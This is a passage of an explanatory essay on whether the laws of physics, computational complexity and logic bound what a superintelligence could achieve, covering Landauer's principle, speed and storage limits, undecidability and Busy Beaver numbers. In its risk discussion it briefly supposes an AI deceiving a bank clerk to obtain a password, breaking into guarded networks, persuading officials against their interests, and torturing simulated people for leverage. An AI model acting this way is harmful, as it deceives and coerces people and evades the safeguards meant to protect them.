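# Can the limits of physics and logic tell us what a superintelligence could do?

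## What does it mean for a limit to settle what a superintelligence could do?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would surpass human beings at virtually every intellectual task. Researchers have long argued over whether it will come and how dangerous it would be. Much of that argument depends on what it could do, such as whether it could cure ageing, run a working simulation of a human brain, or return the climate to its pre-industrial state. A superintelligence would be a physical machine that runs programs, so the laws of physics would limit it, as would the theorems of logic and of computational complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies how many steps a problem takes to solve. People already know a good deal about these laws and theorems, and might hope to use them to work out in advance what the machine could do.

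Some writers conclude that a superintelligence could do something because physics does not forbid it. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*, an introductory text from the website AISafety.info, comes close to this. It says that a superintelligent AI could do anything people could imagine humanity achieving, and more, and that the laws of physics are "the only hard limit". It lists nanotechnology and Dyson spheres (structures that would capture most of a star's light) as physically possible.

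Others argue that if a problem is provably hard, no AI could solve it. In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in the peer-reviewed article *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, announced a formal proof that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". If they are right, the question of what a superintelligence could do doesn't arise, because nobody will build even a machine that matches a person.

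Both inferences start from a premise that may well be true, but each leaves out a different step.

### Superintelligence, capability and bound

Superintelligence here means a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. This definition comes from *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues that Google DeepMind published in June 2026. *From AGI to ASI* gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

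This definition compares a superintelligence with people, so it doesn't guarantee any particular result. Tens of thousands of experts might work on ageing for ten years and fail, and a system that did far better than them might also fail.

A *concrete capability* is a named result in the world that someone can check, such as halting the rise of death rates with age, rather than "mastering biology". A *bound* is a statement, proven or conjectured, that no system can do better than a given amount, such as the statement that no signal can travel faster than light.

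A bridge can illustrate the other two terms. A designer might show on paper that a suspension bridge could cross a strait far wider than any yet crossed in a single span, if its cables were made of a certain fibre lighter and stronger than steel. No law of physics or logic forbids this bridge, so it is *possible in principle*. But if laboratories can make the fibre only in lengths of a few centimetres, the bridge can't yet be built. A capability is *reachable in practice* when a given agent can achieve it from where it starts, with the time, knowledge, materials and access it has. A bridge that is out of reach for one builder today may be within reach of another in fifty years. What a superintelligence could achieve would also depend on its position. *How powerful would a superintelligence become?*, another AISafety.info text, says its power would depend on its cognitive abilities, the technologies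 it invented and the resources it controlled.

The strait example also shows that a bound can be correct but irrelevant. A steel cable breaks under its own weight beyond a certain length, so a steel suspension bridge can cross only a limited width in one span. That limit does not apply to a fibre cable, a row of piers, a tunnel or a ferry, and most people who want to cross do not mind which of these they use.

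### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They sort its fundamental limits into six kinds: fundamental physics, real time, physical manipulation, ignorance and control, complexity, and logic.

Fundamental physics imposes limits such as the speed of light and the impossibility of knowing a particle's position and momentum together with complete accuracy. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) cites both as limits on any thinking machine. Real time is a limit because thinking faster does not speed up some processes, such as a chemical reaction. Physical manipulation is a limit because carrying out a plan requires moving matter, and large masses move slowly.

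An agent has trouble controlling what it can neither measure nor predict. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, uncertainty at the scale of atoms grows until it makes forecasts useless, so some important facts about the future are unknowable at any level of intelligence. Complexity limits apply to problems that a program would solve eventually, but only after an absurd number of steps. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) gives the example of searching for proofs of statements about the real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison. A program can decide every such statement in principle, but the work grows exponentially. Logical limits are stricter, because some families of yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning no single program answers all of them correctly. As Walsh remarks, no growth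 in performance will change that.

Besides these six, Genewein and colleagues discuss a formal ceiling on intelligence. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that collects the highest possible expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach this ceiling. Even AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, and a ceiling on the average does not determine how well any agent could do on a particular problem, such as curing ageing.

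Genewein and colleagues think these limits do not easily allow anyone to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a human brain, or restore the climate and biodiversity to pre-industrial levels. They are equally reserved about whether it could cure all kinds of diseases, unlock fusion power or unify general relativity with quantum mechanics, writing that "These questions cannot be answered today." Their main reason is that a hard problem often has approximate solutions that are good enough. They would therefore begin with evidence about what AI systems achieve and use theory to complement it.

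The word "easily" matters here. The claim is about what anyone can derive from current theory, and it doesn't prove that theory can never decide such a case. In their research agenda, Genewein and colleagues list as an open question whether and when it is possible to predict what a superintelligence will be able to do.

### What a "no" would take

Known limits already settle some cases. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so no intelligence on Earth can send a question there and get a reply within a year. A superintelligence also can't beat a perfect opponent at checkers, because perfect play on both sides ends in a draw. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, cites checkers as a game that researchers have solved completely, leaving no further improvement possible.

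These verdicts are firm because the bound matches the task. The bound on signals covers every kind of message, whether by radio, laser or spacecraft, and it restricts travel time, which is what "within a year" specifies. (The AISafety.info text rightly notes that physicists have revised their laws before, as when relativity replaced Newton's account of gravity. That leaves a little doubt about every physical "no", but it isn't a reason to expect a loophole in any particular one.) A "no" about ageing or the climate would be equally firm only if the bound covered the actual task, at the accuracy the task needs, by every route to the result.

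The proof by van Rooij and colleagues is instructive because it seems to fail at the actual task. In the proof, a learner receives examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The learner must find a program of limited length that picks fitting behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. The proof relates this task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, the examples are strings of digits with yes-or-no labels, and the task is to tell whether some short program predicts the labels perfectly or every short program does barely better than guessing. According to the argument, anyone with a fast method for learning human behaviour could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible on standard assumptions, no such method can exist.

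*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the argument works only for a learner that can handle any source of examples that a fast program could generate. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured source; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method might do well on human behaviour and fail completely on the artificial examples of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case its failure would imply nothing about AI.

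Guerzhoy then shows that the mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. If the proof were sound, ImageNet would therefore be unlearnable, but neural networks learned to classify its pictures more than a decade ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. All that remains of the result is that some functions are easy to compute yet hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

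The objection looks decisive against this proof but, as Guerzhoy points out, it does not show that human-level AI is tractable. A repaired proof may be conceivable, but it would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human data.

A bound may also fail to settle what a superintelligence could do because it covers only exact answers, when an approximate one would be good enough. Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory deals with the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, while much of AI consists of heuristics, methods that often work well without any guarantee. He still maintains that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately". He is probably right, but he does not say which classes. Unless such a class is linked to a concrete task, such as repairing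 ageing tissue, we cannot use his claim to decide whether a superintelligence could do that task.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the limit block every route to the goal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *superintelligence is not omniscience* objects that a superintelligence asked to solve a problem would come up with plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. Similarly, nobody can tell a farmer whether it will rain on a given afternoon next summer, but she can keep her hay dry by building a barn. The limit on forecasting would rule out protecting the hay only if every way of protecting it required the forecast.

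It also matters how far away a limit is. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* grants that chaos and complexity restrict prediction, perhaps including the prediction of human societies, but notes that people need not be anywhere near those limits. Yampolskiy similarly replies to Walsh that limits on intelligence exist but may lie far beyond anything a machine would reach in practice. Neither source shows that the distance is large, but to conclude that a superintelligence could not do something, one has to show that the capability lies beyond the limit, not only that a limit exists.

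### What a "yes" would take

A superintelligence could do something only if there is a series of steps it could carry out from its starting position. The laws of physics and logic must also allow the task, but that alone is not enough.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?* shows how much is still missing after that. The piece, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, starts by comparing transistors, which switch billions of times per second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire about a hundred times per second. Even allowing a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of a single neural spike, the machine is still some 10,000 times faster. The piece presents this as an illustration of what physics permits, not as an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a neuron, and it serves that purpose well enough. It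 then turns to practical power, arguing that an edge in even one or two respects may bring a decisive advantage, as small advantages in technology and strategy did for the Spanish conquistadors.

That second step rests on history, not physics. It may be right, but it does not specify a result or a way to reach it, and faster thinking alone will not supply one. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI may hypothesise new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed but must still confirm them by experiment, at whatever pace the experiment allows. If a reaction takes a week, a mind 10,000 times faster than ours must also wait a week, though it may choose better experiments and run many at once.

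Many capabilities are neither ruled out by a bound that blocks every route to them nor shown to be feasible by a route that someone has worked out. Whether this is true of capabilities involving ageing, brain simulation and the climate has to be examined case by case.

### Why risk analysis depends on the answer

Scenarios of catastrophe caused by AI assume particular capabilities, such as breaking into a guarded network, designing a working device that nobody has built before, or persuading officials to act against their own interest. An analyst who assumes that a superintelligence could do everything physics permits cannot tell likely scenarios from far-fetched ones, or decide which defence to fund first. The opposite mistake, assuming that a limit rules out more than it does, may do more harm. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from their theorem that any AI systems built in the short run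 are "at best decoys" of human cognition. A government that accepted this conclusion could stop preparing for human-level AI because of a proof about a different problem.

A limit on one step rarely rules out a whole scenario, because there may be another way to reach the same goal. Suppose an AI plans to break a strong cipher to enter a bank's network. If the cipher is as hard to break as cryptographers believe, that step fails, but the AI might still get in by persuading a clerk to reveal the password.

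## What do the physical limits on computing rule out?

Every computer uses energy, takes up space and has to send signals between its parts. Physicists have found formulas for the limits on all of these, so we can calculate what a superintelligence's hardware could never exceed. Genewein and colleagues name four limits: Landauer's principle, Bremermann's limit, the Bekenstein bound and the speed of light.

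### The energy it takes to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer cannot erase information for free. Erasing one bit releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The basic laws of motion run backwards as well as forwards, so two different states of a closed system never merge into one. Erasing a bit seems to merge two states, because the bit ends up as 0 whether it started as 0 or 1. The difference between the two starting states must therefore survive elsewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, calls the principle in a sense a straightforward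 consequence of the second law of thermodynamics. *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016) cites an experimental verification that Bérut and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2012.

The principle covers only steps that lose information. The operation AND loses information because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing. In the 1950s John von Neumann speculated that every logical step must use kT ln 2 of energy, but as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), he was wrong. Bennett showed in 1973 that a programmer can rewrite any computation as a series of steps that lose nothing, provided the computer keeps a copy of its input. The energy used by each step in such *reversible computing* can in principle fall towards zero as the machine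 runs more slowly. In practice any machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which does use energy.

Landauer's account still has critics. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) argues that measurement is the step that must produce entropy. The most important objection here is an older one, that reversible steps must also release at least kT ln 2 of heat, in which case reversible computing could not avoid the limit. Bennett responds with detailed models of machines that avoid this heat release, and adds that cells seem to copy DNA into RNA by reactions that are reversible in practice.

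### The speed of a single step

A second limit concerns how fast anything can change. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that an isolated system needs at least

h/4E

seconds to pass from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. Here h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. In a long series of distinct states the minimum is twice as long, h/2E per step. An extra joule can therefore never speed up a computer by more than about 3 × 10³³ operations per second.

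Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. His limit is mc²/h, the total energy of a computer of mass m divided by Planck's constant (c is the speed of light), or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Bremermann's argument also concerned sending bits rather than processing them. The later theorem gives a limit of about the same size through a sounder argument.

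Lloyd used that theorem to describe an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all of its mass-energy went into computing, and each step took the minimum time, h/4E, it would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. But it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like a plasma at a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, it would have to shed heat at 4 × 10²⁶ watts to correct them, which is roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second if each atomic nucleus stored a bit and interacted with its surroundings at the natural rate.

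Lloyd gets from the theorem to a speed limit on computing by assuming that each operation takes the machine to a clearly distinct state, which need not be true. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system for which it is false. The system starts in a state spread over many idle steps that come before the real program. This spread-out state then moves along the program, always overlapping heavily with where it was a moment earlier. However long the program is, the system passes through only about three fully distinct states, so the theorem barely limits its speed. Jordan still expects a ceiling on computing speed once one adds limits on how densely the parts can sit and how fast signals travel, and he leaves open whether his design could survive noise.

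Physicists have not settled on one interpretation of the theorem since. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats Jordan's point, while *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still derives the maximum number of operations from energy alone. The theorem itself is not in dispute, and *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies exactly which systems can reach its minimum time. Lloyd's 5 × 10⁵⁰ is therefore best read as a limit for machines that move from one distinct state to the next, as every ordinary computer does.

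### Storage and distance

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can store at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. The bound comes from reasoning about black holes, which reach it exactly, and it has less experimental support than the other limits. Lloyd estimates that his laptop would hold far less, about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

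The speed of light limits coordination, because a signal needs at least d/c seconds to cover a distance d. Light would cross the ultimate laptop in less than a billionth of a second, but each bit could flip billions of times in that period. Such a machine would therefore have to work on many things in parallel, as would a fast mind spread across the Earth. A message to the far side of the planet and back takes at least 0.13 seconds if it follows the surface. For a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, the speed If Anyone Builds It uses as an illustration, that delay would be like a 22-minute wait for a person. Such a mind could still divide up work that splits into independent pieces, but a single train of thought spanning the globe could not run at full speed.

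### How far away the ceilings are

One point of comparison is Nvidia's DGX H100, a server that companies have used to train and run AI models. It has eight chips, weighs 130 kilograms, occupies 0.15 cubic metres and uses about 10 kilowatts, according to Roberts in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. Each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). An arithmetic operation takes something like a thousand elementary logical steps, so the whole server performs about 10¹⁹ steps per second. Newer chips are faster, but not by enough to matter here.

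| Limit | Ceiling for this server | What the server does | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (Margolus–Levitin, all mass used as energy) | 7 × 10⁵² steps per second | about 10¹⁹ | about 10³⁴ |
| Storage (Bekenstein) | about 10⁴⁵ bits | 5 × 10¹² bits of chip memory | about 10³² |
| Energy per step (Landauer, room temperature) | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | about 10⁻¹⁵ joules | about 400,000 |
| Signal speed (light) | 300,000 km per second | about 200,000 in glass fibre | 1.5 |

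Some physical limits are far closer to current technology than others. The speed of light already constrains how engineers lay out data centres. Current hardware is within a factor of a million of Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit, though reversible computing offers a way around it. The limits on speed and storage are too distant to affect any machine anyone plans to build.

Larger clusters do not narrow the gap in speed, because their mass grows with their output. Roberts estimates that a million of these servers would need as much power as New York City draws at its summer peak. They would perform about 10²⁵ steps per second, while Lloyd's figure for a single kilogram of ordinary matter is 10⁴⁰.

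To show that a physical limit on computing rules out a task, we have to know the least computing the task could take. Nobody knows that minimum for curing ageing or restoring the climate. It might be more than today's clusters can supply, but we have no reason to think it is anywhere near 10⁵⁰ operations.

Even when we know how much computation one method needs, another method may need less. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that there are about as many possible chess games. No computer will ever play through all of them, yet chess programs beat every human player. Progress comes from searching more cleverly. As Genewein and colleagues point out, simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every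 domain beyond toy problems, including chess.

A count of operations is a poor measure of what a machine can achieve, because a better program gets more done without bringing the hardware any closer to its physical limits. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a system to the 2012 standard of image recognition has fallen by a factor of about three each year since then.

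### Trying every key

The energy limit gives a clear answer for at least one task, which is breaking a cipher by trying every key. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key. Many ciphers use 256-bit keys, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possibilities. Suppose an attacker tries them all on a computer that erases just one bit per key. The computer runs at 3 kelvins, close to the temperature of empty space, since cooling it further would itself take energy. Landauer's formula then gives 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules per key, or about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules for the whole search.

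The Sun will give off roughly 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime. Trying every 256-bit key would take the lifetime output of about thirty billion Suns. An attacker who found the key halfway through would save only half of this energy, and a realistic test of a key erases thousands of bits, not the single bit assumed here. Even converting the Sun's whole mass into energy would yield only about 2 × 10⁴⁷ joules. An attacker who controlled a large part of the galaxy's stars could supply the energy, but we can safely say that no superintelligence in our solar system will find a 256-bit key by this kind of search.

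However, the calculation assumes, among other things, that the computer works irreversibly. A reversible computer would have to spend Landauer's minimum energy only on correcting its errors, and could stay within the Sun's lifetime output if it made fewer than about one error per thirty billion keys. The limits on speed don't rule out the search either. At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, a computer as massive as the Earth could try all the keys in about 60,000 years, at one step per key. Nobody has any idea how to build such a computer, but that is an engineering obstacle that Landauer's formula doesn't cover.

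The calculation also assumes that the attacker has no quantum computer. In 1996 Lov Grover published a quantum method that finds a key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, here about 2¹²⁸. If each step erased one bit, the energy needed at 3 kelvins would be about 10¹⁶ joules, which the world's power stations produce in about an hour. The main obstacle is then time, because the steps have to follow one another. At 10¹⁵ steps per second they would take about 10¹⁶ years, and a million quantum computers sharing the work would be only a thousand times faster. The attack still looks hopeless, but now because of the time it would take, which depends on how fast real quantum hardware can run.

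Finally, the attacker may not need to search all the keys. If the key comes from a password that a person chose, trying the most common passwords first may find it in seconds. The cipher may also have a structural weakness that narrows the search, and whether it does is a question for mathematics. Or the attacker may get hold of the key, as with the bank clerk's password. None of these methods requires anything close to 10⁵⁴ joules.

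### Black holes and the intelligence explosion

Roberts, a physicist who works on AI, believes that physics constrains the more extreme scenarios. He objects to imagining an AI with unlimited computing power and then assuming it can do anything that logic permits. His examples include an AI that uses the internet to create artificial life, and one that simulates a person so exactly that they cannot tell whether they are the person or the simulation, then tortures the simulation to get its way.

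Roberts replies that any real AI runs on chips, which have mass. If we keep adding servers at a constant density, the pile's mass grows in proportion to the number of servers, but its radius grows only with the cube root of that number. A mass M collapses into a black hole when it fits within a radius of 2GM/c² (G sets the strength of gravity), so a large enough pile must collapse. Roberts puts the threshold at about 10³⁷ chips. He therefore concludes that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, must stop at some point.

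He is right that it must stop, so any argument that needs infinite computing power fails. But the stopping point is very far away. At the weight Roberts gives for a server, 10³⁷ chips would have a mass of about eighty million Suns. An AI that turned the whole Earth into servers would have around 4 × 10²³ chips, which is tens of trillions of times too few. It could also postpone the collapse by spacing the servers further apart, though they would then communicate more slowly.

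Roberts seems aware of this. He asks whether anything on his list would be impossible with 10³⁶ chips but possible with 10³⁷, and names nothing. He doubts that the limit would stop an AI from doing science. He says he doesn't know whether it would rule out artificial life or simulated people, and that someone should do the calculations. He concludes that physical limits probably don't matter in practice to people who think of AI as a technology, even a transformative one, but probably do to people who think of it as an infinitely powerful god.

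That verdict is reasonable, but it undercuts his larger claim that physics can "cut off the very long tail of AI risk". Most arguments about catastrophe do not depend on a godlike AI. Designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid takes a finite amount of computing, and nobody has shown that the amount is near a physical limit. Physics can rule out a scenario only after someone has worked out what the scenario requires. The simulated people are a good candidate for being ruled out this way, since one could multiply their number by the computing needs of a brain, but estimates of those needs vary widely.

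The economic limits in Roberts's essay would apply much sooner. Starting from a cluster that costs a billion dollars, he counts about five more tenfold increases before a single machine would cost the world's entire yearly output. Spending would therefore stop growing more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before the black hole. Unlike a law of nature, this limit can shift as chips get cheaper and economies grow. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publishers call a rough research note, is about *effective* limits on these feedback loops. Those are more useful for forecasting AI than the ultimate limits.

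### If the physics turns out to be wrong

All these bounds hold only if present-day physics is correct, and some are better supported than others. Landauer's principle follows from thermodynamics, and the Margolus–Levitin theorem from ordinary quantum mechanics. Physicists have tested both theories for about a century or more. The Bekenstein bound depends on how gravity and quantum mechanics fit together, for which there is no complete theory. Lloyd says we need such a theory to know whether anyone could, even in principle, reach the limits of computers compressed to the density of a black hole.

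Yampolskiy also suggests that the constants of nature may change, perhaps faster than an AI improves. This is an implausible way around the physical limits, because light from distant galaxies shows that the constant governing the spectra of atoms has changed by no more than about one part in 100,000 over billions of years, if at all.

A new theory would also have to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it. Relativity, for example, barely changed the predicted flight of a cannonball. New physics might permit denser storage or kinds of computer that nobody has thought of, most likely under conditions far from any explored in laboratories. It could not easily help the attacker with the irreversible computer, because Landauer's figure would have to be more than ten billion times too high for the Sun to power the search.

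Revising the limit on computing speed downward would matter even less. If the limit were twenty orders of magnitude lower, every computer now running would still be far below it.

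## What do undecidability and incompleteness rule out?

The limits of logic are theorems that apply to any computer, however large or fast, whether or not present-day physics is correct. People therefore cite them to argue that there are things AI can never do. Gödel's incompleteness theorems do limit what anyone can prove in mathematics, but they have very little to do with most decisions. The Indian Express' *Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, a 2026 editorial, asks whether AI could solve every problem that preoccupies mathematicians, or be a perfect guide for decision-making, and suggests that the theorems may set a limit.

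### Halting, Rice and Gödel

Some programs finish and others run forever. For example, a program searching for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if one exists. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that none exists, and nobody has proved it.

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no single program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will end. This makes the halting problem *undecidable*. To see why, suppose someone had written such a program, called Halts. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and runs Halts to check whether P would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Halts outputs yes and stops if it outputs no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever Halts outputs. Halts is wrong either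 way, so no such program can exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. If a property depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide which programs have it. Printing 7 on every input is such a property. Given a program P and an input for it, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs P on the given one, discards the result and then prints 7. The new program has the property exactly when P stops, so a program that could test for the property could also solve the halting problem.

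Rice's theorem does not cover whether a program stops within a million steps, or questions about the program's text, such as whether it has more than a thousand lines. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that, for this sort of reason, the theorem cannot in general settle whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent or moral.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, covers every set of axioms that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), that a program could list, and that includes basic arithmetic. For any such set, there is a statement of arithmetic that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

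bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* explains how a program can produce such a statement. Suppose a set of axioms proves only true statements, and a program searches all the proofs from those axioms for a proof that the program itself never stops. If it found one it would stop, and the axioms would have proved something false. So it never stops, and the axioms cannot prove that it doesn't.

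### One question or infinitely many

Undecidability applies to infinite families of questions, never to a single yes-or-no question. For example, if one program only prints "yes" and another only prints "no", one of them correctly answers whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. We don't know which, but Turing's theorem is not the reason. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will harm people, which is also a result about all programs and not any particular one.

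Turing's proof also leaves open how often a method must fail, since it shows only that every method gets at least one case wrong or never answers it. A superintelligence that writes its own software can avoid such cases by writing only programs simple enough to check. Engineers already do this, and Alfonseca and colleagues give train scheduling as an example.

Incompleteness applies to single statements, but always relative to a chosen set of axioms. If one set can neither prove nor disprove a statement, some larger set will settle it. Mathematicians then need a reason to believe the added axiom, and the larger set still leaves other statements unsettled.

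### The Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver function, S(n), shows both effects in actual numbers. It is defined using Turing machines, which are simple computers that read and write symbols, here only 0 and 1, on an endless tape. Each machine has a fixed number of states, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it does next. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states can take before halting, if it starts on a tape full of zeros. If such a machine is still running after S(n) steps, it will never halt. A program that could compute S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for these machines, so no such program exists.

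Some individual values of the Busy Beaver function can still be proved. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth, predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth to be 47,176,870. In 2024 an online collaboration, many of whose members had no academic post, proved it. The proof, described in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and a proof checker called Coq has verified all of it. No universal method was available, so the collaborators wrote many partial ones, each for a large family of machines. None of these methods worked for thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

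With six states the mathematics gets much harder. *At the Limits of Computability* (dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,094 six-state machines that were still unresolved in August 2026. One of these, Antihydra, amounts to repeatedly updating a number that starts at 4 and a counter that starts at 0. If the number n is even, it becomes 3n/2 + 2 and the counter goes up by 2. If n is odd, it becomes 3(n + 1)/2 and the counter goes down by 1. The sequence begins 4, 8, 14, 23, 36. The machine halts if the number is odd when the counter is at 0.

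Nobody knows whether this ever happens. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the counter rises by half a point per turn on average, so Antihydra very probably runs forever, but this is not a proof. Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI system that found and proved exact rules of this kind for eleven more machines, but it is still not known whether those machines halt.

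Incompleteness limits what can be proved about larger machines. Most mathematicians work within a system of axioms called Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. A programmer can build a Turing machine that goes through every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever. But ZF cannot prove that it does, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(n) for machines of that size.

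In 2016, Adam Yedidia and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the first explicit machine that ZF cannot settle. According to bbchallenge, they noted that listing the theorems would take a great many states, so they used a statement about graphs by the mathematician Harvey Friedman instead. Their machine had 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record for the fewest states was 432 in August 2025 and fell to 215 in October 2026, after several improvements that people made with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. The smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20.

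If ZF is consistent, no superintelligence will ever prove the value of S(215) from the axioms of ZF, however much time or hardware it has. This limit matters less if we allow other axioms. Most mathematicians who rely on ZF already believe it is consistent, and anyone who accepts that as an extra axiom can prove in one line that the 215-state machine never halts. To find S(215), they would still need to settle which of the other 215-state machines halt.

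### Can undecidability reach the physical world?

Turing's theorem is about programs, but Fox thinks a superintelligence almost certainly could not get around it with some exotic physical process. As far as we know, quantum mechanics describes every physical system. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps far more slowly. If so, no physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine could not. Physicists call this the physical Church–Turing thesis, and it is a well-supported conjecture, not a theorem. Genewein and colleagues note that not everyone accepts it. Roger Penrose, for example, has suggested that understanding consciousness may need new physics that no computer can simulate.

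The best-known undecidable question in physics concerns the *spectral gap*, the energy needed to lift a material from its lowest-energy state to the next one up. The gap strongly affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can decide, for every possible set of interactions between neighbouring particles, whether a material has a gap. They described an infinite flat grid of particles and chose the interactions so that the grid's lowest-energy state records a running Turing machine, and so that the presence of a gap depends on whether that machine halts. A program that could always tell whether there is a gap could therefore solve the halting problem. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) reports that physicists later extended the result to particles in a single line.

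The proof needs an infinite grid, because a machine that never halts needs unlimited room to run. A real crystal has a finite number of particles, so a program can calculate its energies to any accuracy in a finite number of steps. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* mentions the objection that this makes the theorem meaningless.

That objection goes too far. Physicists often calculate small samples and extrapolate to large ones, and the theorem implies that no general rule determines how large a sample they need. For some interactions, the gap may appear or vanish only at an enormous size. But the objection is sound as a point about what a superintelligence could achieve. A superintelligence could learn how a particular crystal behaves by measuring it. It could also choose materials whose behaviour it can predict, and nobody has shown that any useful material is among the undecidable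 cases.

The finite calculation may still be hopeless in practice. For just 300 particles with two states each, the full table of numbers that describes the energies has about 10⁹⁰ rows, more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is a problem of size, and a cleverer method may avoid it.

### AIXI as a ceiling

The halting problem means that no computer can run AIXI, the ideal agent that Genewein and colleagues treat as the upper end of machine intelligence. At every moment, AIXI considers all the programs that could have produced what it has observed, giving shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. To do this exactly, it would have to know what each program will do next, including programs that run forever without producing anything, and no method can identify all of those. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with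 more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each further gain.

AIXI is the best possible agent by a measure called the Legg–Hutter score:

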